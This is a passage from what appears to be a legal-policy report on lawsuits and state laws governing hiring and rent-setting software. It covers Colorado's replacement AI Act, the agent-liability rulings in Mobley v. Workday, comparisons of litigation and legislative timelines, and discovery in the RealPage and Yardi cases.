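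The Justice Department argued that the act would make companies discriminate in order to comply. Hiring software will usually produce some disparity between groups. An employer who fears liability will adjust the software until the disparity disappears, and the only sure way to do that is to take race and sex into account. This risk is real, but the same argument would apply to federal job-discrimination law, which has recognised disparate impact for decades and so also gives employers a reason to watch for disparities. Employers can also often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by having the software ignore gaps in a résumé that have little to do with the job. The act's exemption for diversity was easier to attack because it openly excused differential treatment, but legislators could have deleted it without changing the rest of the act.

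No judge has ruled on any of this. Weiser did not oppose the federal intervention, and he, xAI and the department jointly asked for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on April 27. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), bars Weiser from opening an investigation or enforcing the act over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction. It covers violations by anyone, not only xAI, and applies to any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session.

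Colorado replaced its AI Act within weeks. Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, after large majorities in both chambers voted for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change partly to xAI's suit and partly to two years of industry pressure and the governor's own doubts. The working group had finished its draft before xAI sued, so the suit probably sped up the replacement more than it caused it.

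### What the replacement requires

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems in consequential decisions | Software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice before use, explanation after a bad outcome |
| Testing | Risk program and regular impact assessments | None, though companies must keep records for three years |
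| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "algorithmic discrimination," the duty to prevent it, and the exemption for diversity. Employers must tell applicants that they use the software, which they can do with a prominent public notice. If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, explain the software's role, and tell the applicant how to learn the product's name, version and maker and the kinds of personal data it used.

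The rejected applicant can then correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but not a prediction or a score. The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review," to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output.

These duties uncover less discrimination directly than impact assessments might have, because no one has to test the software for it. But they should make lawsuits easier, since an applicant who knows which product scored them, and on what data, has some of the information needed to bring a claim under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law. The new act preserves such claims and confirms that both developers and employers can be liable. Courts must divide liability by relative fault, so a developer 30% at fault for a $100,000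 loss would normally owe $30,000. Any contract term requiring one company to cover liability for the other's own discrimination is void. Colorado's legislators have settled much of the question of when a software seller is liable for state claims, while federal judges are still working it out for claims under much older federal statutes.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave his office $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. From 2028, he must report to legislators each year how many actions he brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. These reports are an inexpensive way to find out whether the law works, and New York City had no comparable check until the Comptroller investigated.

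### What counts as influence?

Colorado's definition avoids New York City's main loophole. Software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, are much narrower. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only software that makes a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California also exempts smaller businesses, while Colorado does not. The three definitions lead to different results for the invented employer.

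| How the employer uses the software | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects applicants and nobody checks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its score counts for 60 points of 100 | Covered | Covered | Exempt if a qualified person decides |
| Its score counts for 40 points, like the interview | Exempt | Covered | Exempt if a qualified person decides |
| It summarises résumés without scoring or ranking | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt if a qualified person decides |

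Colorado's version is the hardest to evade, because an employer has to show that the score made no real difference, which is hard to do when it pays for scores. It also covers more uses that do little harm. As in New York City, much depends on the agency's rules. Weiser's office published a draft on August 11, and Byte Back (2026) noted that it proposed detailed standards for material influence and extended duties to "midstream" developers, companies between the original maker and the employer.

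In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) objected to parts of the draft. He asked the office to narrow a presumption about material influence to match the statute and to allow at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this does not bind it later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, urged stronger rules for both this act and a new Colorado law on chatbots.

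The pause in xAI's case may matter more than either side's comments. xAI must file its request within 28 days of the rules' final adoption, and as of November 16 the docket listed none. If Weiser adopts the rules on January 1, the last day the statute allows, xAI will have until January 29 to file, and the judge may then take months to rule. Companies will have duties from January 1, but unless the judge changes the order, Weiser can never pursue violations from before the ruling. Nobody else can enforce the new duties, so they will be close to voluntary for a while. Colorado's older discrimination law will still apply.

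xAI's case against the new act looks weaker. The equal-protection claim has lost most of its target, and the duties that remain are mostly factual notices, which courts tend to review leniently. The act also exempts general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid it. xAI could probably keep Grok outside the act by adopting such terms, and a judge may ask what injury the company would then suffer.

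### Why did the 2024 act fail?

Polis said the act created a "complex compliance regime" and that legislators should simplify it. Industry agreed and wanted larger changes. BSA, a software trade group, had proposed its own edits to the text by December 2024, and Davis Polk (2026) notes that the replacement dropped many of the most controversial parts, including the risk programs, the impact assessments and the duty of care. The federal government objected less to the paperwork than to the state asking companies to prevent unintentional disparities at all. The replacement's sponsors took a middle position, keeping the idea that people deserve to know when software influences a decision about them but leaving discrimination to the older statutes.

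The complaint about complexity is plausible, particularly for a small employer that buys its software and cannot inspect how it works. But legislators revised the act based on predicted compliance costs, before any employer had completed an assessment under it, any official had enforced it, or any court had interpreted it. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has not produced a quantitative estimate of those costs even for the narrower rules. Supporters of the original act could fairly answer that the state abandoned its strongest protection without learning whether it worked.

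Colorado postponed its whole act, which allowed time for negotiation but produced no evidence. It might have learned more by starting smaller. It could have required impact assessments only from developers and large employers for two years, then used the results to decide whether a general duty of care was practical.

The European Union has also postponed its rules. Its AI Act of 2024 classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk and requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight, originally from August 2026. Monitaur, a company that sells AI-governance software, puts the delay at 16 months, which would move the start to December 2027. European regulators will therefore have no experience of enforcing these duties on hiring software for at least another year, although employers that have already prepared may be able to report what the work cost.

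## What has Mobley v. Workday decided so far?

Colorado's new act confirms that a company selling hiring software can be liable when the software discriminates. Federal job-discrimination law has no provision about software, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether its older wording covers companies that sell hiring software. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in a federal trial court in California, has ruled that it can. No judge has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

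### Suing the seller

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that screen applicants through Workday's platform, and that all of them turned him down. One application he submitted at 12:55 a.m. was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay on software vendors' liability, notes that Mobley's February 2023 complaint named only Workday, not any employer.

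The surviving part of Mobley's case is disparate impact, so he doesn't have to prove intent. He has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its software on employers' existing staff, so it favours applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

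The suit relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (for race and sex), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. These federal statutes restrict employment agencies, which find workers for employers, and employers above a minimum size. A software seller does not clearly fit either category. But all three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and most of the argument so far has been about that phrase.

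### The 2024 rulings on agents

Mobley first described Workday as an employment agency. Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024, partly because he had not specified whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). She let him try again with other legal theories.

The second attempt produced the most important ruling so far, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin held that a company becomes an employer's agent, and can be liable itself, when the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés, because earlier courts had considered which function the employer delegated,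 not how the agent performed it. In one of those cases, an outside administrator was liable for calculating retirement benefits from tables that favoured men. Under Workday's argument, Lin wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

Workday relied on an earlier decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin answered that the decision protected individuals with limited resources, whose employers were liable anyway and could control them. She imagined a vendor that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable.

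Workday had also argued that legislators should fix any gap in the law, even as some legislators were waiting for the courts. Lin replied that there was "no need to wait for a legislative fix," because Congress had dealt with the problem by including agents.

The judge dismissed two other theories. She held that Workday is not an employment agency, because Mobley found the vacancies himself and Workday only screened him afterwards. She also held that he had not shown intent, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as wanting them. She dismissed the employment agency theory for good, but Mobley may ask to revive the intent claim if discovery produces evidence for it.

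The ruling also distinguished vendors that take part in hiring decisions from vendors that don't. Chang has proposed how to extend that distinction to cases Lin did not consider.

| What the vendor supplies | Is the vendor an agent? | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that an employer uses to drop applicants over 40 | No | Lin |
| The email program that sends rejections | No | Lin |
| AI that rejects applicants or recommends who advances | Yes, if the plaintiffs prove their allegations | Lin |
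| AI recommendations that recruiters review | Depends on whether recruiters almost always follow them | Chang |
| A freely published AI model that the employer runs itself | No | Chang |

### How much do 100 rejections prove?

Lin found Mobley's claim plausible because of his unbroken run of rejections, some of them in the middle of the night, and his allegation that Workday's AI relies on biased training data. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row.

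Mobley's rejections alone don't prove discrimination, because the odds of rejection differ between applicants. A person who has to apply for 100 jobs may be aiming at crowded vacancies or have a weaker résumé than average, and among millions of applicants some will have very long runs of rejections. His record justifies an investigation, which is all a judge decides at this stage. Proof would require comparing how the software treated large numbers of older and younger, or Black and white, applicants.

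### The collective of applicants over 40

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations." Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either sent the result to the employer or automatically rejected the applicant.

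Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." An applicant marked "low" could count as someone denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether applicants marked "good" or "fair" count too.

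Workday also argued that its customers use the features differently and that applicants vary too much to share a case. Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older people has one answer, however much weight each employer gives the scores. Members of the collective don't have to show that they would have got the job. Having to compete on unequal terms is enough to ask for an order stopping the practice, although their qualifications could matter to any claim for money.

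In July 2025 Lin added to the case two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired the year before. Chang infers that a vendor's liability depends on what its software does in hiring, regardless of its brand. But Lin left Workday free to argue later that the features work too differently to be treated as one system, and Workday is now making that argument.

### The 2026 rulings on age and on California law

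Workday next argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held the same. Lin disagreed on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had cited Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants, and she answered that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments.

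The company also said that a 2017 decision in the same court, which favoured applicants, no longer held after the Supreme Court stopped judges in 2024 from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin found that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. She added that judges may still be persuaded by an agency's view, as she was by the long-standing position of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws.

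Lin dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim in March but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls the tools at its California headquarters. On June 22 Lin held that this connection was enough for California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to apply, even to applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that made agents directly liable for their own conduct. Workday therefore cannot escape liability merely because its customers might not be liable under California law.

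The amended disability claim also survived. A cancer survivor with asthma alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. Lin struck a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because she had not given permission to add either.

If the ruling stands, California law could protect applicants across the country from any vendor that runs its screening from the state. But the court ruled only on allegations, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove where the screening happens.

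According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, because an appeal would not advance the case. The only reported appellate decisions on that question therefore still favour employers, and if the parties settle, the Ninth Circuit may never answer it in this case.

### Where the case stands

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Reports of the November filings mention no trial date. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment "within the next few years."

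Workday now mainly argues that the plaintiffs lack evidence. It says that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, since each customer chooses whether to turn the features on. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery does not include it.

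One of its comparisons is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Equal rejection rates for older applicants in the two groups would be good evidence for Workday. But most applications fail at any employer, so Lin can learn very little from the fact that both groups rejected people. The missing age analysis is a much bigger problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove a disparity by age and that the software caused it.

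In May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it (Maatman and colleagues describe the order in a separate analysis). The ruling gives vendors a reason to run such tests through their lawyers.

### What happens when the federal agency withdraws

In April 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, arguing that he had plausibly described Workday as an agent. Chang reports that the agency removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website on January 27, 2025, a week after the administration changed. On April 23, President Trump signed an order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

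The suit went on because the order controls federal agencies, not private plaintiffs or judges. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and only Congress can remove it. Chang argues that the agent theory is equally safe because it rests on the statute's wording and ordinary agency law and does not depend on the EEOC's guidance. That seems right, although an appeals court could still read "agent" more narrowly than Lin did.

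The federal retreat also removed less enforcement than it might appear. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. Its 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup concerned software that allegedly rejected applicants above fixed ages, which is closer to Lin's spreadsheet than to machine learning. But applicants did lose a government body that could have investigated vendors without first finding a rejected applicant and a willing lawyer.

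Private enforcement depends heavily on those lawyers. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel." They disputed her criticism and said they were talking to the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the advocacy group for older Americans, about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). How long legislators wait for *Mobley* therefore depends partly on how one legal team is staffed.

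### A different route against Eightfold

Applicants who sued Eightfold AI in a California court in January 2026 relied on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute instead of discrimination statutes. They allege that the company compiled reports on them from unverified outside sources, without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success." Chang thinks they chose these statutes because Eightfold's software only makes recommendations to recruiters, which makes it harder to call the company an agent.

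On this theory the plaintiffs need to prove only that Eightfold broke the rules on reports about people, not that its software is biased. The suit may therefore be easier to win than *Mobley*, much as Illinois workers could win by showing that a consent form was missing, but legislators would learn less about discrimination from it.

### What could legislators write now?

California's civil-rights regulators defined a responsible vendor in rules that took effect in October 2025. Under those rules, an agent is anyone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer," including through an automated system. Chang notes that this closely follows Lin's 2024 reasoning. Another state could copy the definition and add Lin's spreadsheet example as an exclusion. Congress could also end the disagreement over older applicants by naming them in the age statute,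 which would be better than leaving their rights to depend on where they sue.

Legislators could turn Lin's test for who was denied a recommendation into a duty to keep records and give notice. If vendors had to store each score and employers had to tell applicants about it, Workday could not now argue that nobody knows whom its software scored. Colorado's act will require part of this from January. Legislators would also have to decide how to test for age bias when application data omits age. Lin has suggested stand-ins such as graduation year.

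None of these provisions depends on Workday losing. They settle who is responsible for the software and what evidence must exist. Legislators could have adopted them before 2023, though the suit has made it much clearer which gaps matter. A ban on screening software, or a limit on the disparities it may produce, would need the finding that the court in *Mobley* has not yet made.

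## How long did the courts take?

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, so by early December 2026 he had waited more than 45 months for a finding on discrimination. The wait was about 66 months counting from June 2021, when he filed the EEOC charge required before a federal job-discrimination suit. Judge Lin will decide who may sue together at a hearing in March 2027, and a merits ruling would come later.

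Several other lawsuits that legislators have been watching took as long or longer. The table counts months from filing. The last column gives the median wait for a civil trial in the same federal court in the year to June 2026, from U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* and its companion tables for the other circuits.

| Case | Filed | Months to first merits ruling | Months to the end of the case | Court's median wait for trial |
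|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook face-recognition class action | 2015 | None | About 70 (settlement) | 29.9 |
| *Cothron v. White Castle* | December 2018 | None | More than 60 (settlement) | 48.4 |
| Truck drivers v. BNSF | April 2019 | 42 (jury verdict) | Settled after the verdict | 48.4 |
| *Williams v. Detroit* | April 2021 | None | 38 (settlement) | 42.1 |
| RealPage class actions | October 2022 | None | 48 (settlement) | 27.5 |
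| *Mobley v. Workday* | February 2023 | None after 45 | Pending | 29.9 |
| *Woodruff v. Detroit* | August 2023 | 24 (summary judgment) | Appeal planned | 42.1 |
| District of Columbia v. RealPage | November 2023 | None after 37 | Pending | Local court |
| *Mach v. Yardi* | February 2024 | 20 (summary judgment) | 20 (judgment for Yardi) | State court |
| Justice Department v. RealPage | August 2024 | None | 21 (consent decree) | 25.5 |

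Three of the ten cases produced a merits ruling, and five others ended without one. All three rulings came within 4.4 years, the limit for waiting to be worthwhile in the earlier worked example. But that limit assumed that the court always rules. Once the example allowed for settlements, waiting was worthwhile only if at least five in six cases produced a ruling, far more than the three in eight here.

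Rulings on what a law covers came sooner. About 14 months after the first suit, the Tennessee judge decided which of the renters' claims against RealPage could go ahead. About 17 months after Mobley filed, Lin ruled that a software seller can be an employer's agent. A legislator who only wants to know whether an old statute covers a new kind of company might therefore get a trial court's answer in a year and a half, but finding out whether the product breaks the law takes much longer.

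### Why *Mach* finished first

In *Mach*, the two sides agreed in October 2024, eight months after the renters sued, to begin discovery with the one question that could be answered from Yardi's source code. Judge Markman of the Alameda County Superior Court heard the motion for summary judgment nine months after the agreement and granted it three months later. In the order, the judge credited Yardi's "forthright decision to produce its source code" early in the case.

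Yardi (2025) says it asked the court for a chance to show what its software does. Companies that expect their code to clear them have good reason to ask, while those whose code would support the complaint are more likely to fight document requests and then settle. Quick merits rulings will therefore tend to favour defendants, and legislators shouldn't treat a few of them as a fair sample of the industry.

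The same claims against the same software have moved more slowly in federal court. The judge in *Duffy* let the renters' suit go ahead in 2024. Monterose (2026) reported in *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* that the renters were still opposing Yardi's request for summary judgment in March 2026, five months after Yardi won in California. The California judgment doesn't bind the federal judge, so Yardi has to win the argument again.

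### What slowed the others

The RealPage class actions were slow partly because there were so many of them. The first came three days after ProPublica's October 2022 story, according to Saving Journalism's *ProPublica's reporting helped get a software company sued. Was their reporting fair?*, and dozens followed. Combining them in Nashville spared other judges from deciding the same questions, but it left one judge to manage claims against RealPage and about 50 landlords, each with its own lawyers and its own reasons to settle or hold out. The class was also large, covering anyone who rented directly from a landlord at a property licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website.

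One settlement can speed up the next. Nelson reports in *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* that the Justice Department's decree requires RealPage to cooperate in the department's case against landlords that used its software. Two of those landlords have since proposed settlements. Settling is good for the department and probably for tenants, but it makes a merits ruling in that case less likely.

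Disputes over who may sue together have taken up much of *Mobley*. Lin provisionally approved the age collective 27 months after the suit began, and Workday is now asking her to break it up. These disputes determine whether Workday faces a handful of plaintiffs or potentially millions, and they delay a decision on whether the software discriminates.

*Cothron* shows how long an appeal in the middle of a case can take. In August 2020 the trial judge agreed with Cothron that each scan counts separately, and White Castle appealed before there was a final judgment. The federal appeals court passed the question to the Illinois Supreme Court in December 2021, and that court answered it in February 2023, 30 months after the trial judge's ruling. The case then settled without a ruling on whether White Castle had broken the act.

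Even so, that delay was more useful to legislators than a quick settlement would have been, because the answer bound every Illinois court and exposed a flaw in the statute. In *Mobley*, by contrast, Lin refused Workday's request for an early appeal, which keeps the case moving but delays any Ninth Circuit ruling.

### The usual pace of a federal case

Most federal civil cases end much sooner than these did. The median time from filing to disposition was 6.9 months in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. A year earlier it was 22.5 months, probably because the federal court in northern Florida was clearing a large backlog. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists 148,428 cases from that court in the year to September 2025, which was 42% of the national total, with a median age of almost four years.

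The stage at which a case ends is a better guide to how long it takes. In the same table, the median was 5.1 months for cases that ended without any action by a judge, 15.9 months for those that ended during or after the pretrial stage, and 30.7 months for those that ended during a trial.

Trials before a judge also start sooner than jury trials. U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials* counts 1,495 completed trials in the year to September 2025. The median time from filing to trial was 28.6 months for judge trials and 37 months for jury trials, though parties may choose judge trials for simpler disputes. Judge trials are more useful to legislators because judges give reasons for their decisions.

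A legislator who waits for a trial can expect it to take about three years, and longer in some courts. The median wait is just over four years in the federal court in Chicago, which hears many of the Illinois biometric cases. The loser can then appeal, and a verdict may not hold, as in the BNSF case.

Some prominent cases were slower than the base rate, and one was faster. The RealPage class actions lasted about 20 months longer than the median wait for a trial in Nashville and never went to trial. By the end of June 2026, *Mobley* was among the 16% of its court's pending civil cases, about 3,000 in all, that were more than three years old. But the court ruled against Woodruff in much less time than the median Detroit case takes to reach trial.

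### How long the laws took

Legislating first isn't always faster. A statute may take a long time to have any effect, and legislators may have to correct it or defend it in court.

| Law | Enacted | Later event | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act | 2008 | Legislature limited damages, August 2024 | About 16 years |
| San Francisco face recognition ban | May 2019 | Supervisors made an exception for phones, December 2019 | 7 months |
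| New Orleans face recognition ban | Late 2020 | Council partly reversed it, July 2022 | Under 2 years |
| New York City hiring-software law | December 2021 | Enforcement began, July 2023 | 19 months |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Legislature replaced it before it took effect, May 2026 | 24 months |
| Berkeley rent-software ban | March 2025 | Narrower version took effect, January 2026 | 10 months |
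| New York State rent-software ban | October 2025 | Judge blocked a central part, September 2026 | 11 months |

New York City took almost as long to start enforcing its law as the California court took to decide *Mach*. Colorado spent longer than that on an act that never protected anyone. By contrast, New York State's ban on rent-setting software took effect two months after the governor signed it, about five months before the Justice Department's decree was in force.

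Illinois looks much slower than San Francisco, but the 16 years overstate how slowly its legislature reacted, because most of that time passed before the courts revealed the problem. Hardly anyone sued under the act until 2015, and the legislature changed the damages clause 18 months after *Cothron* had made the cost of counting every scan unmistakable.

### Changes before any judgment

Companies and police forces often change their practices long before a court rules. RealPage had altered its software by the time it settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the decree would confirm the legality of the company's "prior and planned product changes," Nelson reported. Weissman said RealPage settled for certainty and finality and to avoid protracted litigation.

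The threat of liability had therefore led to some changes without a ruling. But a company can reverse changes to its product once the pressure has gone, unless it is bound by a decree like RealPage's, which lasts up to seven years.

Detroit's police moved faster than RealPage, announcing limits on the use of matches in photo lineups within days of Woodruff's suit. The court ruled against her two years later, and a legislator who looked only at that ruling would miss the suit's effect on police policy. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the legal risk, and the *Williams* suit was already pending.

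Facebook announced the end of its face recognition system in 2021, after settling a lawsuit in Illinois but before Texas sued. No court had found that the company broke the Illinois act, but it could see from the settlement what further claims might cost, which probably influenced the decision.

Changes like these are good for the people affected, but they make litigation less informative. By the time a judge rules on a product, the seller may have replaced it, so a legislature that copies the ruling may be regulating software that people no longer use.

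### Did the lawsuits or bans lower rents?

Nobody seems to have measured how long the courts took yet. The available studies instead examine how much the software raised rents.

The best-known estimate of the cost to renters comes from *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. For each metropolitan area, the council estimated how far landlords using RealPage's software could mark up rents by coordinating, then subtracted the mark-up that a model predicts if each landlord maximises profit independently. The resulting cost came to nearly $4 billion in 2023, and the council considered this conservative, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

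If that estimate is right, the $359,925,000 class settlement fund is less than a tenth of one year's overcharge, for a class period of just over seven years. But the estimate depends heavily on the model's account of how landlords would compete without the software. Another published estimate of the rent increase is roughly 1.5%, or about $30 a month on a $2,000 apartment, far below the double-digit overcharges of a typical cartel. RealPage maintains that its use of data lowered rents.

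A second approach compares real buildings over time. *Key Findings*, from a UC Berkeley School of Information project, uses difference-in-differences. Suppose rents rise 6% in buildings that adopt the software and 4% in similar buildings that don't. The method attributes the extra two percentage points to the software. The project found statistically significant rent effects associated with RealPage but didn't claim to have proved collusion. Rents could also rise because the software spots demand better than the previous manager did.

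Researchers could use the same method in reverse, by comparing rents before and after San Francisco's ban with rents in a similar city without one. They would face at least two problems. Sellers were already changing their software while the lawsuits were pending, so there is no clear date when the old practice stopped. And if the software had weakened competition, landlords who never used it could have charged more too. Their rents would then also fall after a ban, and the comparison would understate its effect.

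Researchers also need to know which buildings use which software, and landlords don't have to tell them. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) suggests that any costs of coordination fall unequally on renters. It proposes requiring publicly traded property companies to name their rent-setting software in their annual reports, so that researchers and regulators can follow the effects as they happen. A state could adopt a similar rule for large landlords without deciding whether the software is illegal.

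### Disputes that never reached court

The ten lawsuits are a poor sample of disputes over these technologies. All are American, and they became prominent because they were large, shocking or legally new. Large cases have more parties and more money at stake, so they probably take longer than ordinary ones. The Illinois biometric act alone has produced well over a thousand suits, of which the table includes only three.

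The table also leaves out everyone who never sued, including rejected applicants and arrested people who never learned that software was involved. Others will have accepted a payment before filing, or signed contracts that require private arbitration. Hardly any of these disputes will produce a public ruling, so the share of all disputes that lead to a merits ruling must be far lower than three in ten.

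Counting from the filing date also leaves out part of the wait. Robert Williams sued 15 months after his arrest, and the RealPage class period starts four years before the first complaint. Any tenants who overpaid in 2018 waited eight years for the settlement.

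## What did discovery reveal that legislators lacked?

Legislators who wait this long expect evidence in return, especially documents and source code that a company would not volunteer to a committee. Lawsuits produced a good deal of such evidence about rent-setting software but much less in the other three fields. Several of the best-known facts came from government investigators, reporters or the companies' own briefs. In *Mobley*, a judge kept some of the most useful evidence from both the plaintiffs and the public.

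### RealPage's internal documents

When the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, their complaint quoted internal documents and sworn testimony from the company and its customers. A RealPage executive had said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding versus essentially trying to compete against one another." Another told a landlord that competitors' data could show where the landlord "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase" that day. One landlord liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, which the landlord called "classic price fixing."

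These quotations were in the complaint that opened the case, so they cannot have come from discovery in that case. The department probably obtained most of them through civil investigative demands, which let it compel documents and testimony before suing. The Antitrust Civil Process Act keeps this material confidential but allows the department to give it to Congress, so a congressional committee could have asked for it before the complaint was filed.

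Legislators already knew the basic mechanism. ProPublica had reported in October 2022 that RealPage's software drew on competitors' private data, and San Francisco's supervisors first voted to ban such software in July 2024, a month before the Justice Department sued. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative said in *DOJ Complaint Reveals Startling New Details about RealPage's Alleged Collusion* (2024) that the complaint's details confirmed "what many have suspected."

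The new evidence mostly concerned intent, which matters a great deal in an antitrust case, where the plaintiff has to prove an agreement, but less to a city that bans the software regardless of intent. The department's account of how RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations was more useful for drafting a law. Pricing advisors monitored whether landlords complied, an "auto accept" setting took the decision away from staff, and RealPage trained landlords to offer fewer free months. A ban that covers only competitors' data does not address any of these practices.

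The department chose the quotations, and no trial tested them. RealPage replied that its software recommends lower rents as well as higher ones and never advises landlords to keep vacant apartments off the market, Courthouse News reported. Facts can also easily change before they reach legislators. The department had alleged that RealPage held about 80% of the market for commercial rent-setting software, but the same article said that about 80% of the country's multi-family rental properties used RealPage's management software. RealPage's own expert put its share of New York's rental units at about 2%. The department's figure and the expert's could both be roughly right, because one measures share of the software market and the other measures share of rental units.

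### Inside Yardi's source code

*Mach v. Yardi* is the best example of discovery correcting what outsiders believed. The renters' complaint alleged that landlords entered signed rents and occupancy into Yardi's property-management program, and that the pricing program automatically extracted this data and used it to calculate rents for competing landlords.

The two sides agreed to investigate that claim first. According to an order from the Superior Court of California, County of Alameda, they asked whether and how Yardi used its customers' pricing data "to inform, train, or otherwise calculate" recommendations to other customers. The question was well chosen because it covered both the data that the program looks up when it prices an apartment and the data that had shaped the program earlier. It also left difficult issues, such as market power and damages, for later.

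Yardi gave the renters the source code of its program, now called Revenue IQ. Experts examined the code and traced what information could go into a recommendation.

| Information | Where Yardi gets it | Can it affect another landlord's recommendation? |
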